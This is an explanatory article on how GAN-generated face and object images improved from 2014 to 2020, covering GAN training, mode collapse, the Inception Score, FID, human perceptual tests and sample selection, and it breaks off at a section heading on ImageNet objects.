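# How fast GAN-generated images improved, and why the pace surprised researchers

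## What GANs are and what is claimed about their progress

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks trained against each other to make images. One network produces images, and the other estimates how likely each image is to be a real photograph. Ian Goodfellow devised the method in 2014 and published it with seven co-authors. The first GAN faces were small, grey and blurred, but by the end of 2018 GANs could produce large colour portraits of people who do not exist. People now often use a row of five faces showing this change to argue that AI advances faster than its own experts expect.

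GANs have since lost their lead, and most image generators are now diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. The period when GANs led is over and well documented, so it is possible to check the claim that the row of faces is meant to support.

### Image generators before 2014

A generative model learns from a collection of examples and then makes new ones of the same kind. After training on a few thousand photographs of cats, it should produce new pictures of cats. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017), a written version of a conference lecture, describes this task in terms of probability. The example photographs come from an unknown distribution, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible grid of pixels, high for grids that look like cats and close to zero for television static. The model estimates that distribution. Some models can then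 calculate how probable a given picture is, while others, including GANs, mainly generate new pictures.

Generating images is difficult because there are so many possible pictures. A colour image only 32 pixels on a side consists of 3,072 numbers, and almost every combination of them is noise.

The Boltzmann machine, an older approach, assigns every possible picture a number called its energy, with lower energy meaning a more likely picture. Turning energies into probabilities requires a sum over all possible pictures, which can be computed only in trivial cases. Researchers therefore approximated it with a Markov chain, a long run of small random changes that moves a picture toward ones the model rates as likely. Training ran two processes side by side, one adjusting the model and one refreshing its samples. Goodfellow recalled in *Ian Goodfellow*, a Lex Fridman Podcast episode recorded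 in 2019, that this worked well on handwritten digits, but that the Montreal lab could not keep the two processes in step when it tried colour photographs. The chains also tended to produce soft images, because they move easily between different kinds of picture only if the distribution is somewhat blurry.

The other main approach was only months old. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced the variational autoencoder, or VAE, in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), and tried it on handwritten digits and a small set of face images. A VAE has an encoder, which compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from the list. Given a random list, the decoder produces a new picture, usually a blurry one. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, traces the blur to the training objective of most basic VAEs, which amounts to the squared difference,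 pixel by pixel, between output and original. When several sharp pictures are equally plausible, the output with the smallest expected error is their average, which is blurry. Goodfellow's tutorial gives an example of the same effect, in which a network trained with squared error to predict the next frame of a turning head drew a head with blurry eyes and almost no ears.

Goodfellow concluded in the tutorial that the reason GANs produce sharp images was "not entirely clear", so it may be too simple to say that they are sharp because they do not average. Goodfellow had once believed that the type of statistical distance a GAN minimises explained the sharpness, but gave up the idea when GANs that minimised the same distance as VAEs still produced sharp samples.

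### One round of the game

The picture-making network, called the generator, turns a latent vector (a list of random numbers) into an image. The judging network, called the discriminator, takes an image and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that it is real. Both start untrained, so the first images are noise and the first estimates are worthless. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) describes a round of training as follows.

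1. Draw a batch of latent vectors and run them through the generator, which gives a batch of fakes.
2. Draw an equally large batch of real images from the training collection.
3. Run both batches through the discriminator and adjust its parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) slightly, so that its estimates rise on the real images and fall on the fakes.
4. Draw fresh latent vectors and make new fakes. This time leave the discriminator as it is and adjust the generator, so that the discriminator's estimates for the fakes rise.

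Then the cycle repeats many thousands of times. Step 4 works because the discriminator is itself a network, so the standard training algorithm, backpropagation, can work backwards through it to calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the estimate. The generator never receives a real photograph. It learns about faces only from corrections passed back through the discriminator. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with each side's improvement forcing the other to improve.

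The whole game fits in one line:

min over G, max over D of V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real image and D(x) is the discriminator's estimate for it. The latent vector is z, G(z) is the image the generator makes from it, and D(G(z)) is the discriminator's estimate for that fake. E means the average, over real images in the first term and over random draws of z in the second. V is the total. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily: a real image that gets an estimate of 0.9 adds a penalty of about 0.1, and one that gets 0.01 adds a penalty of 4.6. "Max over D" means that training adjusts the discriminator to raise the total toward its maximum of zero, where every real image gets 1 and every fake gets 0. "Min over G" means that training adjusts the generator to lower the same total. G appears only in the second term, so the generator can lower the total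 only by making fakes that get higher estimates.

When the generator matches the distribution of real images exactly, even the best possible discriminator can do no better than chance. If a picture turns up with probability *a* among real images and *b* among generated ones, the estimate that maximises the total for that picture is *a*/(*a* + *b*). A picture three times as common among the real images should therefore get 3/4. When the distributions match, *a* equals *b* for every picture, so the best estimate is always 1/2. The total is then −log 4, about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, against a best-responding discriminator, the generator can push the total no lower and can reach this value only by matching the real distribution.

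The proof assumes that both networks have unlimited capacity and that the discriminator reaches its best response at every step. Real networks meet neither condition. The formula also had to be changed before it would train well. Early in training, the fakes are so poor that the discriminator gives them estimates near zero, where the formula's second term is almost flat, so the generator gets hardly any correction. The 2014 paper proposed training the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead. For a fake with an estimate of 0.01, this makes the correction 99 times as strong, measured at the discriminator's raw output.

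### Mode collapse and unstable training

The best-known failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image whatever latent vector it receives. The 2014 paper warned of it under the name "the Helvetica scenario". If the discriminator is held fixed, some image, perhaps one particular dog, gets the highest estimated probability of being real. The basic discriminator judges images one at a time, so nothing penalises repetition, and the generator scores best by producing that dog every time. Once the discriminator has learned to reject the dog, the generator moves on to something else. Goodfellow's tutorial reproduces an experiment by Metz and colleagues on toy data with several separate clusters, in which the generator moved from one cluster to the next and never covered them all.

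The formula puts "min over G" on the outside, so the generator is supposed to find a distribution that holds up against every possible discriminator. Training by small alternating adjustments does not enforce that order. It often behaves as though the order were reversed, in which case collapse is the correct solution. According to the tutorial, total collapse is rare in practice, but partial collapse is common. A batch may have the same colours throughout, or contain several views of the same dog. This matters when judging progress by eye, because a few excellent pictures can come from a generator that makes little else.

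Collapse is one form of a wider problem, which is that GAN training may not settle. Most neural networks train by lowering a single number, which usually falls reliably. In a GAN, each player's step changes the slope the other is following. In the tutorial's smallest example, one player controls a number x and tries to lower the product xy, while the other controls y and tries to raise it. The game has a resting point at x = y = 0. But if both players follow their slopes continuously, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x, so the pair travels in a circle around that point. From (1, 0) it goes to (0, 1), then (−1, 0), then (0, −1), and back to the start. With steps of any finite size, it spirals outwards.

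GANs often circle during training, moving from one kind of sample to another without settling. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Networks for Image and Video Synthesis*, compare the training to chasing a moving target, and say that a discriminator that grows too strong can cause the generator to break down numerically. Goodfellow's lab mates had doubted from the start that anyone could train one network inside the training loop of another. Their objection was reasonable, and Goodfellow told Peter Bauman, in *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs* (2025), that this complication is a large part of why other methods eventually overtook GANs.

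### The image collections

How good a GAN looks depends heavily on the pictures it learns from. Six collections recur in the record:

- MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training.
- The Toronto Face Database contains small greyscale photographs of faces.
- CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of thing, such as cars, cats and dogs.
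- CelebA contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities.
- ImageNet, in the version that GAN researchers use, contains about 1.2 million photographs with labels for a thousand kinds of object.
- FFHQ (Flickr-Faces-HQ) contains 70,000 portraits at 1024 by 1024 pixels, which researchers at the chip maker Nvidia gathered from the photo site Flickr.

Faces are the easiest of these subjects after digits. Goodfellow told the newsletter The Batch, in its *GAN Special Issue!*, that the first GAN face was less of a revelation than people assume. The Toronto faces were all centred and looking straight at the camera, so even principal component analysis, a simple and much older statistical technique, could make "pretty good faces". ImageNet is far harder because its objects differ in shape, position and background. GANs for ImageNet are usually class-conditional, meaning the generator receives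 the kind of object to draw along with the latent vector. Nvidia's researchers had another reason to prefer faces. They told Scientific American that people find it very easy to judge whether a face looks right.

### Two rows of faces

On 15 January 2019 Goodfellow posted a row of five generated faces on Twitter. He captioned it "4.5 years of GAN progress on face generation" and linked to five papers, as reproduced in Mathpix's *Generative Adversarial Networks*. Liu and colleagues, who reprint the row, identify the models: the original GAN (June 2014), DCGAN (November 2015), CoGAN (June 2016), progressive GAN (October 2017) and StyleGAN (December 2018). The first face is a grey smudge with recognisable features, while the last could pass for a studio portrait.

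Eleven months earlier, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) had printed a shorter row of four faces, from the same papers as the first four in Goodfellow's tweet, in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by 26 authors from universities, OpenAI and other organisations. They wrote that AI systems could now make images "nearly indistinguishable from photographs", where a few years earlier the results had been crude, and warned of impersonation and of generated content that sways public opinion. The faces appear next to a graph showing that the best image recognition systems had improved from about 70% correct to 98%, past a human benchmark of 95%. Brundage and colleagues called the faces "even more striking", which they may be, but unlike the graph they have no scale or human benchmark. People who reuse the picture tend to leave out the report's caution that researchers often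 flock to a task because it is tractable, so fast progress on popular tasks means less than it seems to.

Goodfellow's row spread quickly. In 2019 the machine-learning company FloydHub used it in a history of GANs. That March the blogger Adrian Colyer began a review, *Large scale GAN training for high fidelity natural image synthesis* (2019), by remarking that such tweets "really bring home how fast things are improving". Colyer then guessed that the field was nearing the top of an S-curve, but said the guess might well be wrong. Ngo (2023) makes the broadest form of the argument, about AI in general, in *Visualizing the deep learning revolution*. Ngo argues that capabilities have made huge jumps, mainly because a handful of fairly simple algorithms have been scaled up, and that very few people predicted anything near this speed.

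Those are three claims, and for GAN images each needs evidence of its own.

Five faces cannot show how much the images improved, if only because one picture per model does not show how good or how varied each model's other images were. Specialists disagreed about the progress even at the time. In *Open Questions about Generative Adversarial Networks*, Odena (2019) wrote that practical improvements were arriving "almost too quickly to keep up with", but also that less had happened by other metrics and that researchers still disagreed about how to evaluate GANs.

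The row does not show what caused the improvement. Ngo attributes it to scale. Brundage and colleagues, writing about AI as a whole, list computing power alongside better algorithms, shared software, larger datasets and commercial investment. Colyer, writing about one large GAN from 2018, credited partly its size and partly "a clever aggregation of techniques" that kept it stable.

To judge whether GANs improved faster than people expected, we need a record of those expectations as well as the images. The best evidence would be forecasts recorded before the result, with a date or probability attached. Retrospective surprise, where someone says afterward that the result came sooner or went further than they had expected, is much more common. Goodfellow's tweet is neither, since it gives a span of time and five links but includes no one's earlier predictions.

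## How to measure whether a generated image looks real

Researchers comparing a generator from 2014 with one from 2018 first have to decide which image collection to use, whether to assess single images or everything each generator can produce, and whether the judge will be a computer program or a panel of people. The two generators probably learned from different photographs and produce images at different sizes, so unless the comparison uses one image collection, part of the difference in results will come from the pictures.

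In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) distinguish fidelity, which means that each image resembles the real ones, from diversity, which means that the output covers the whole range of the real collection. A generator should also make new images, not reproduce its training photographs. One that only reproduced a hundred memorised portraits would have excellent fidelity but little diversity, and would make nothing new.

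The usual statistical measure is the probability that a model assigns to real images. GANs do not calculate it, so researchers have mostly relied on automatic scores instead. These are cheap and repeatable, and anyone can calculate them later for an old model, which matters because the two best-known scores date from 2016 and 2017, after the first GAN faces. Human tests come closer to what people mean by "looks real", but they cost money, and their results depend on how the experimenter sets up the task. Odena thought a human judge would be ideal apart from the expense. A cheap substitute is to train a new classifier to tell real images from fakes, but one small defect repeated in every fake can decide the result.

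### The Inception Score

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, proposed using an existing image classifier as the judge. Their choice, the Inception network, had learned from ImageNet to assign a picture a probability for each of a thousand kinds of object. A recognisable picture should get a confident answer, and a varied set of pictures should get many different answers. The Inception Score (IS) combines the two:

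IS = exp( E[ KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ] )

Here x is a generated image and y is a class, such as "dog". The classifier gives image x a probability p(y|x) of belonging to class y, and p(y) is the average of that probability over all the generated images. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far an image's class probabilities are from the average ones. It is the sum, over all classes, of p(y|x) times the logarithm of p(y|x)/p(y). E is the average over images, and exp undoes the logarithm.

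Suppose a generator draws ten kinds of object equally often, and the classifier recognises every one with certainty. For a picture of a dog, p(y|x) is 1 for "dog" and 0 for everything else, while p(y) is 1/10 for "dog". The sum has a single nonzero term, log(1 ÷ 1/10), or log 10. Every other picture gives the same value, so the score is exp(log 10) = 10. If the generator collapses and draws only dogs, p(y) for "dog" rises to 1, the logarithm is zero, and the score falls to 1, the minimum. Smudges that leave the classifier equally unsure about every picture also score 1. The score is therefore an effective count of recognisable classes, with a maximum of 1,000. Real ImageNet photographs score about 331, according to *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026).

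In the same example, a generator that could draw only one dog, one bridge and one picture from each of eight other classes would also score 10 if it kept repeating those ten images. The score doesn't compare generated images with real photographs, so it doesn't account for how much real dogs vary. The score is also an odd choice for portraits, since ImageNet has no category for a person or a face.

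Salimans and colleagues reported that the score agreed well with human judgement, and advised calculating it on about 50,000 images. They called it a rough guide and said it should be used only to evaluate models trained for some other goal. A generator trained directly to raise the score would produce adversarial examples, which are images that fool the classifier without looking right to people.

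### The Fréchet Inception Distance

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, brought real photographs into the calculation. Their paper is mainly about how fast each half of a GAN should learn, but it is also the origin of the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which became the standard score. The calculation goes like this:

1. Run the real photographs through the Inception network, but stop just before it assigns classes. At that point the network represents each image as 2,048 numbers, called features.
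2. Do the same with 50,000 generated images.
3. For each set, calculate the average of every feature and the covariance, a table of how the features vary and how they vary together.
4. Treat each set as a Gaussian, a bell curve in 2,048 dimensions, and calculate the distance between the two.

FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr( C + C_w − 2(C C_w)^½ )

In the FID formula, m and C are the averages and covariance of the generated images' features, and m_w and C_w are those of the real images' features. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the generated ones have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, FID is (0 − 1)² + (2 − 1)² = 2. A generator that had the right mean but produced only one image would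 have a standard deviation of 0 and score 4, so FID penalises lost variety as well as wrong content.

A lower score is better, and the minimum is zero. The score is a squared distance, so a fall from 40 to 10 halves the distance itself. Real photographs do not score zero even when compared with other real photographs. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives a score of 1.68 for ImageNet's validation images, which are separate from its training images.

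Heusel and colleagues tested FID by adding noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls, and black and white specks to celebrity photographs. In a sixth test, they replaced some of the faces with ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily as each kind of damage increased, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or even moved the wrong way. This is good evidence that FID detects gross faults in a set of images, though it is harder to tell whether it can rank two good generators.

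### What a low FID can hide

FID takes its features from a network trained to classify objects in ImageNet photos. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) mapped which parts of an image affect the score most. In generated portraits, these parts were mostly outside the face. ImageNet has no "face" category, and the network responded instead to things like seat belts, bow ties and mortarboards. In generated images of cats, which do have ImageNet categories, the score depended more on the cat itself.

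They then showed how much of the score this could account for. They made 250,000 images with StyleGAN2, an image generator from Nvidia, and, without altering the images, searched for a way to sample 50,000 of them that would make FID as low as possible. FID fell by 66% for faces, from 5.30 to 1.78, and by 72% for pictures of places. A real improvement of that size would be obvious, but the selected images looked much like the rest. When they recalculated the distance for faces using features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, the same selection lowered it by only 4%.

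Training can also skew FID unintentionally. Some GANs use a discriminator pretrained on ImageNet, which can pass information about ImageNet's categories to the generator. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that one such GAN produced faces with many more distortions than StyleGAN2's, even though the two models had roughly equal FID.

Critics do not fully agree on what the features leave out. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that recognition networks learn to ignore texture and sharpness, even though people notice both. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues cite evidence that ImageNet classifiers rely more on texture than on shape. In either case, a feature that helps identify an object may be a poor guide to whether the picture is fake.

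FID also depends on details that have nothing to do with the generator. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured one unchanged face generator and got an FID of 11.65 with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images, 8.31 with 10,000 of each, and 5.30 with 50,000 of each. Using another software library's copy of the Inception network instead of the original lowered the last score from 5.30 to 3.69. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) notes that differences in how programs resize images can shift the score by several more points. A two-point gap between scores from different papers may therefore not reflect any difference in image quality.

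FID needs many images because the covariance of 2,048 features has about 2.1 million separate entries to estimate. *MIND* (2026) notes that with no more than 2,048 images the estimate is rank-deficient. FID also resizes each image to the Inception network's input size of 299 pixels on a side, so a 1024-by-1024 portrait loses more than nine tenths of its pixels before the calculation begins. FID therefore measures very little of the fine detail that made the later portraits famous.

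Generated images can also differ from real ones even when the averages and covariance of their features match. Suppose a feature is always either −1 or +1 in real images, equally often, but follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in generated images. Both sets have the same mean and standard deviation, so the distance is zero, although most of the generated values never occur in real images.

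FID does not detect copying and can even reward it. Vashist and colleagues took real ImageNet training photographs and scored them as if a generator had made them. Ten thousand of them got an FID of 4.13, and 50,000 got 0.85. A program that only returned stored photographs could thus score better than the 1.68 that Yang and colleagues report for new real photographs. Several researchers have proposed separate scores to detect copying, but Stein and colleagues found that none of the three they tested was reliable. Two of them gave nearly the same results when the researchers substituted photographs that the generators had never seen and so could not have copied. They recommend searching the training collection for near-duplicates of each generated image, which is laborious. They found such copies on the small CIFAR-10 collection, but no conclusive evidence of pixel-for-pixel copying on ImageNet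 or faces.

FID also combines fidelity and diversity in one number. Researchers have tried to separate them into precision, the share of generated images that fall near some real image, and recall, the share of real images that fall near some generated one. But the definition of "near" can be too loose. When Vashist and colleagues added increasing distortion to 5,000 photographs, precision stayed at 1.00, the maximum. They were promoting their own replacement metric, but the test is simple and doesn't depend on it.

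The most serious objection to FID is that its rankings don't match people's judgements. Stein and colleagues collected 207,000 judgements from more than 1,000 paid participants on images from 41 generators. On three of the four image collections, diffusion models fooled people most often, yet GANs often had the lower FID. The researchers checked whether poor variety explained the diffusion models' worse scores, and it did not. Most of the mismatch disappeared when they replaced the Inception features with those of DINOv2, a newer network trained without labels.

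Despite that finding, FID is still useful for a history of GANs. The clearest misranking was between GANs and diffusion models, and people saw no clear difference between the two on faces. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID reliable for tracking a single training run, and say that when a small adjustment improves FID, the images usually look better too. They distrust it when two models differ a lot in design or training. GANs from 2015 and 2018 differ that much, so a large fall in FID between them is good evidence of improvement, but a small fall is weak evidence.

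By 2026, FID was no longer useful for judging the best generators. Yang and colleagues trained a generator to lower FID directly and reached 0.72 on ImageNet, less than half the value for real validation photographs, even though people can still clearly tell the best generators' images from real ones. Salimans and colleagues had warned of a similar problem with the Inception Score ten years earlier. Better features may not fully solve the problem. According to *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026), how well FID tracks quality depends on how tightly clustered the real images are, and this is also true when the features come from DINOv2.

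### Asking people

The simplest human test is to show someone an image and ask whether it is real. The results depend heavily on who is judging and whether they get feedback. Salimans and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, an equal mix of real images and images from their best CIFAR-10 model. The workers were right 78.7% of the time, while the researchers themselves scored above 95%. When the researchers told workers about their mistakes, the workers learned what to look for and the results changed drastically.

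Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) designed *HYPE* (Human eYe Perceptual Evaluation) to standardize these choices so that scores would be comparable. Half the images come from the generator and half from its training collection, and the judges know the proportion. Each judge must first pass a test of 100 images by correctly identifying at least 65% of the real images and 65% of the fakes. The researchers estimate that one person in a thousand would pass by guessing. Judges earn two cents for each correct answer, typically about $12 an hour. Thirty new judges assess each model.

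The test has two versions. In the timed one, a judge sees an image for half a second, followed by scrambled images that wipe out the afterimage. The judge then says whether the image is real and learns whether that answer was right. Consistently correct answers shorten the next exposure by 30 milliseconds, and mistakes lengthen it by 10, but it always stays between 100 milliseconds and one second. The exposure a judge settles at is roughly the shortest that allows about 75% accuracy. A longer exposure means the generator's images are harder to tell from real ones. The test takes each judge an hour and costs about $360 per model.

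The untimed version costs about $60. Each judge sees 50 real and 50 fake images for as long as they like, and the score is the percentage of wrong answers. A score of 50% means people did no better than chance. The two versions ranked the models in the same order on faces.

HYPE's judges have an incentive to be careful, and an entry test excludes those who are worst at the task. Its scores therefore measure how well a generator's images fool alert and fairly skilled people, who are harder to fool than someone scrolling past a profile picture.

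### Correcting for a lean towards "real"

An error rate of 50% is ambiguous. If half the images are real, a judge who can't tell real from generated and a judge who answers "real" every time will both get about half the answers wrong. In one HYPE run, judges called 62% of the generated celebrity faces real, and 61% of the real ones. They could not tell the two apart, and they leaned towards answering "real".

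Psychologists separate ability from leaning with a measure called d-prime:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of fakes that a judge calls fake, and F is the share of real images that the judge calls fake. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A suspicious judge who calls 84% of the fakes and half of the real images fake has a d-prime of 1. So does an even-handed judge who calls 69% of the fakes and 31% of the real images fake. In the HYPE run just described, H was 37.8% and F was 39.3%, which gives a d-prime of −0.04, or practically zero.

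Some experiments show a real and a fake image side by side and ask which is which. This is an easier task. The underlying model assumes that each image gives the judge an impression of fakeness that varies from image to image along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the curve for fakes sits d-prime higher than the curve for real images. With a pair, the judge picks the image that seems less fake as the real one. The difference between two such impressions has mean d-prime and standard deviation √2, so

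accuracy with a pair = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a share. With one image at a time and equal numbers of real and fake, the best possible accuracy is Φ(d′ / 2). The same ability therefore produces different percentages:

| d-prime | Accuracy with a pair | Best accuracy with one image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 60% |
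| 1 | 76% | 69% |
| 2 | 92% | 84% |
| 3 | 98% | 93% |

Similar names can refer to different test designs. Shen, RichardWebster and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of the Human Perception of Synthetic Faces*, used "two-alternative forced-choice" to describe showing 176 workers pairs of faces, one real and one synthetic. Stein and colleagues use nearly the same name for showing one image and asking whether it is real. A reader who wants to convert either result to d-prime has to check how many images were shown at a time.

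The study by Shen and colleagues shows how many other details can vary between studies. They paid participants $5 for 50 pairs and set no time limit. Only half of their synthetic faces came from a GAN, and the rest were patchworks of real photographs. They also cropped every face and resized it to 300 by 400 pixels, so flaws visible at full size may have been lost. These choices are legitimate, but they make the study's percentages hard to compare with HYPE's.

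### Hand-picked samples and truncation

Every measure described so far assumes that the images are a fair sample of the generator's output, but published images often aren't. If one image in twenty is convincing, someone who generates a hundred has a 99% chance of getting at least one convincing image to publish. Automatic selection can also make a generator's images look more real. When Salimans and colleagues kept only the top 1% of their CIFAR-10 images by Inception Score, the workers' accuracy at telling real images from generated ones fell from 78.7% to 71.4%, with no change to the generator.

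Truncation has a similar effect but is applied before the image is generated. It draws latent vectors only from values near the centre of their range. Most values used in training fall there, so the generator is trained less on extreme values and more often produces malformed images from them. In StyleGAN, the face generator that made the last portrait in Goodfellow's row, a related method moves a transformed version of the vector part of the way towards the average, which makes the faces cleaner and more alike.

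Zhou and colleagues measured this trade-off between realism and variety with StyleGAN portraits. Truncation made the faces look more real, raising the human error rate from 19.0% to 27.6%, but it also made them less varied, which worsened FID from 4.4 to 13.8. Truncation did not clearly help with BigGAN, a generator of ImageNet objects, where judges' error rates with and without it were too close to tell apart.

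Truncation also complicates a result that people cite against FID. Zhou and colleagues found practically no correlation between FID and human error rates on faces, but they had only six cases, and two of those used truncation, which pushes the two measures in opposite directions. The much larger study by Stein and colleagues is better evidence that FID and human judgments differ. Researchers can also accurately present their best-looking faces at one truncation setting and their best FID at another.

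### A checklist for claims of realism

- Are the images a random sample? If someone chose them, out of how many?
- Did the researchers use truncation, and at the same setting for the pictures, the FID and the human test?
- Do the models under comparison share a training collection and an image size?
- For an FID, how many images went into it, and did the same software produce both scores? Is the gap larger than those details could explain?
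- Did anyone search the training photographs for near-copies?
- For a human test, who were the judges, how long did they look and at what size, and did they get feedback or pay for accuracy?
- Did they see one image or a pair, and does the paper give the errors on real and fake images separately?

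## How far the images improved between 2014 and 2020

The papers behind Goodfellow's row of faces do badly on that checklist. The first three contain no realism scores for faces comparable with later ones, and they use different photographs at different sizes. The later papers are better documented and together give a fairly detailed record in two series, one of portraits and one of class-conditional pictures of ImageNet objects.

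### Six generators of faces

The first five models in this table supplied the faces in Goodfellow's row. The sixth, StyleGAN2, came out eleven months after he posted it.

| Model | Date | Training photographs | Width in pixels | FID on CelebA-HQ | FID on FFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | June 2014 | Toronto Face Database | 48 | – | – |
| DCGAN | November 2015 | 350,000 faces from the web | 64 | – | – |
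| CoGAN | June 2016 | CelebA | 128 | – | – |
| Progressive GAN | October 2017 | CelebA-HQ | 1,024 | 7.79 | 8.04 |
| StyleGAN | December 2018 | FFHQ | 1,024 | 5.17 | 4.40 |
| StyleGAN2 | December 2019 | FFHQ | 1,024 | – | 2.84 |

Researchers at Nvidia calculated all of these FIDs, including those for Progressive GAN, which was their earlier model and their baseline for StyleGAN. CelebA-HQ is a set of 30,000 CelebA photographs that they had reworked to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

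A typical face from the 2014 GAN is grey and soft, with the eyes, nose and mouth in the right places but almost no fine detail. Goodfellow and colleagues published randomly chosen samples beside the most similar training photographs to show that the network had not memorised its examples. FID did not exist yet, so they estimated how probable real faces were under the model. They put a small bell curve around each generated image, added up the curves, and measured the height of the total at each real test image. Higher scores are better. The GAN scored 2,057 for faces, and an older type of network called a stacked contractive autoencoder scored 2,110. The margins of error were 26 and 50, too wide to rank the two. The team warned that this way of estimating probability works poorly for data with many dimensions, and claimed only that their samples were "at least competitive" with those of the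 better existing models. The GAN's faces were therefore about as good as other methods could produce in 2014.

By November 2015 the faces were in colour. For *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) searched the web for the names of 10,000 people, ran a face detector on the 3 million images they found, and trained DCGAN on about 350,000 faces. A typical result has believable colouring and a readable expression, but the two halves of the face often don't match and the hair runs into the background. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the network learned useful features, so they tested how well it helped to classify photographs and didn't score the pictures it generated. They made some of the printed faces from the average of three latent vectors, because single vectors gave unstable results.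 Averages lie closer to the centre of the range, so averaging works much like truncation.

In *Coupled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Liu and Tuzel (2016) designed CoGAN to make matching pairs of pictures, such as the same face with and without glasses, after training on unmatched ones. Realism was not the aim here either. CoGAN's celebrity faces are larger than DCGAN's but still smeared, especially around the hair. Liu and Tuzel used handwritten digits to measure how well the pairs matched. They gave no score for the realism of the faces because they thought all the popular measures had problems.

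The next step in the row, from CoGAN to Progressive GAN, is the biggest visible jump, with 64 times as many pixels. Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017), in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, printed large portraits of imaginary celebrities, with skin texture and separate strands of hair. Many would pass for photographs at a glance, but on a closer look earrings often didn't match and backgrounds turned into abstract shapes. The team had selected the portraits in the main text, and put a larger set in an appendix. They wrote that "there is a long way to true photorealism", although they felt that convincing realism might now be within reach, especially for celebrity portraits.

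Fourteen months later, Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) introduced StyleGAN in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, along with the FFHQ collection, which varies much more in age, ethnicity and image background than CelebA-HQ and includes more glasses and hats. StyleGAN generated even these accessories well. FID on FFHQ fell from 8.04 to 4.40. Because FID is a squared distance, the distance itself shrank by about a quarter. The researchers disclosed that they used truncation to make the paper's unselected set of portraits but calculated every FID without it.

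Nearly all faces generated by StyleGAN contain a small blob that looks like a drop of water, according to *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021). Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, traced the blobs to a step inside the generator that rescales its signals. The blob was sometimes hard to see in the finished picture but still present in the network's internal signals. It was missing from perhaps one image in a thousand, and those images were severely corrupted. A second flaw appeared in video. When a face should have moved smoothly across the picture, the teeth or eyes could stay in place and then jump to a new position.

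StyleGAN2 removed the blobs that were StyleGAN's best-known defect, but this lowered FID only from 4.40 to 4.39. Other changes brought it down to 2.84. Across all the changes, precision fell from 0.721 to 0.689, while recall rose from 0.399 to 0.492. By those measures the gain was in variety, although viewers would have noticed the missing blobs first. The researchers found a similar mismatch between scores and visible quality in images of cats. Two of their generators had the same FID, 8.53, but small changes to the latent vector altered the picture much less in one than in the other, and they found that this smoothness was associated with better-formed cats.

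### What the row of faces leaves out

Each of the five models in Goodfellow's row learned from a different collection of photographs. The pictures also grew about 455-fold, from 2,304 pixels to more than a million. Printed at the same size as the others, the first face will look blurred however good the generator was, as would a real photograph with so few pixels. The quality of the training photographs matters too. In tests on ordinary CelebA, Nvidia's researchers noticed that some of Progressive GAN's pictures were blurry or had jagged edges because the network had copied those faults from the originals.

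The papers also differ in how they chose which images to print. Goodfellow and colleagues showed random samples, the Progressive GAN paper showed selected faces, and the StyleGAN paper showed random samples after truncation. All three choices are legitimate, but they make the gap between the first model and the later ones look somewhat larger than it was.

Like the Toronto faces, the FFHQ portraits are all centred. Software aligned and cropped every photograph, and paid workers then removed the occasional statue, painting or photograph of a photograph. A network trained on such pictures can learn roughly where an eye belongs without having to work out where the person is. StyleGAN's results on other subjects suggest how much this helped. Its FID was 8.53 on cats, at only 256 pixels on a side, and Karras and colleagues attributed this to variation in the animals' poses, the backgrounds and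 how close the camera was. Bedrooms, whose layout is more predictable, scored 2.65, and their most objectionable faults were often compression damage copied from the training photographs. FIDs from different collections are not strictly comparable, but the researchers' comments on the pictures also suggest that a predictable layout helped.

Only the later models in the face series can be compared on a common metric. FID on FFHQ fell from 8.04 with Progressive GAN to 2.84 with StyleGAN2, 26 months later. Because FID is a squared distance, the distance itself shrank by about 40%. The evidence for earlier years is visual. It is strong evidence of improvement, since a Progressive GAN portrait is obviously better than the earlier blurry grey images, but it can't be used to calculate a rate.

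### Objects from ImageNet

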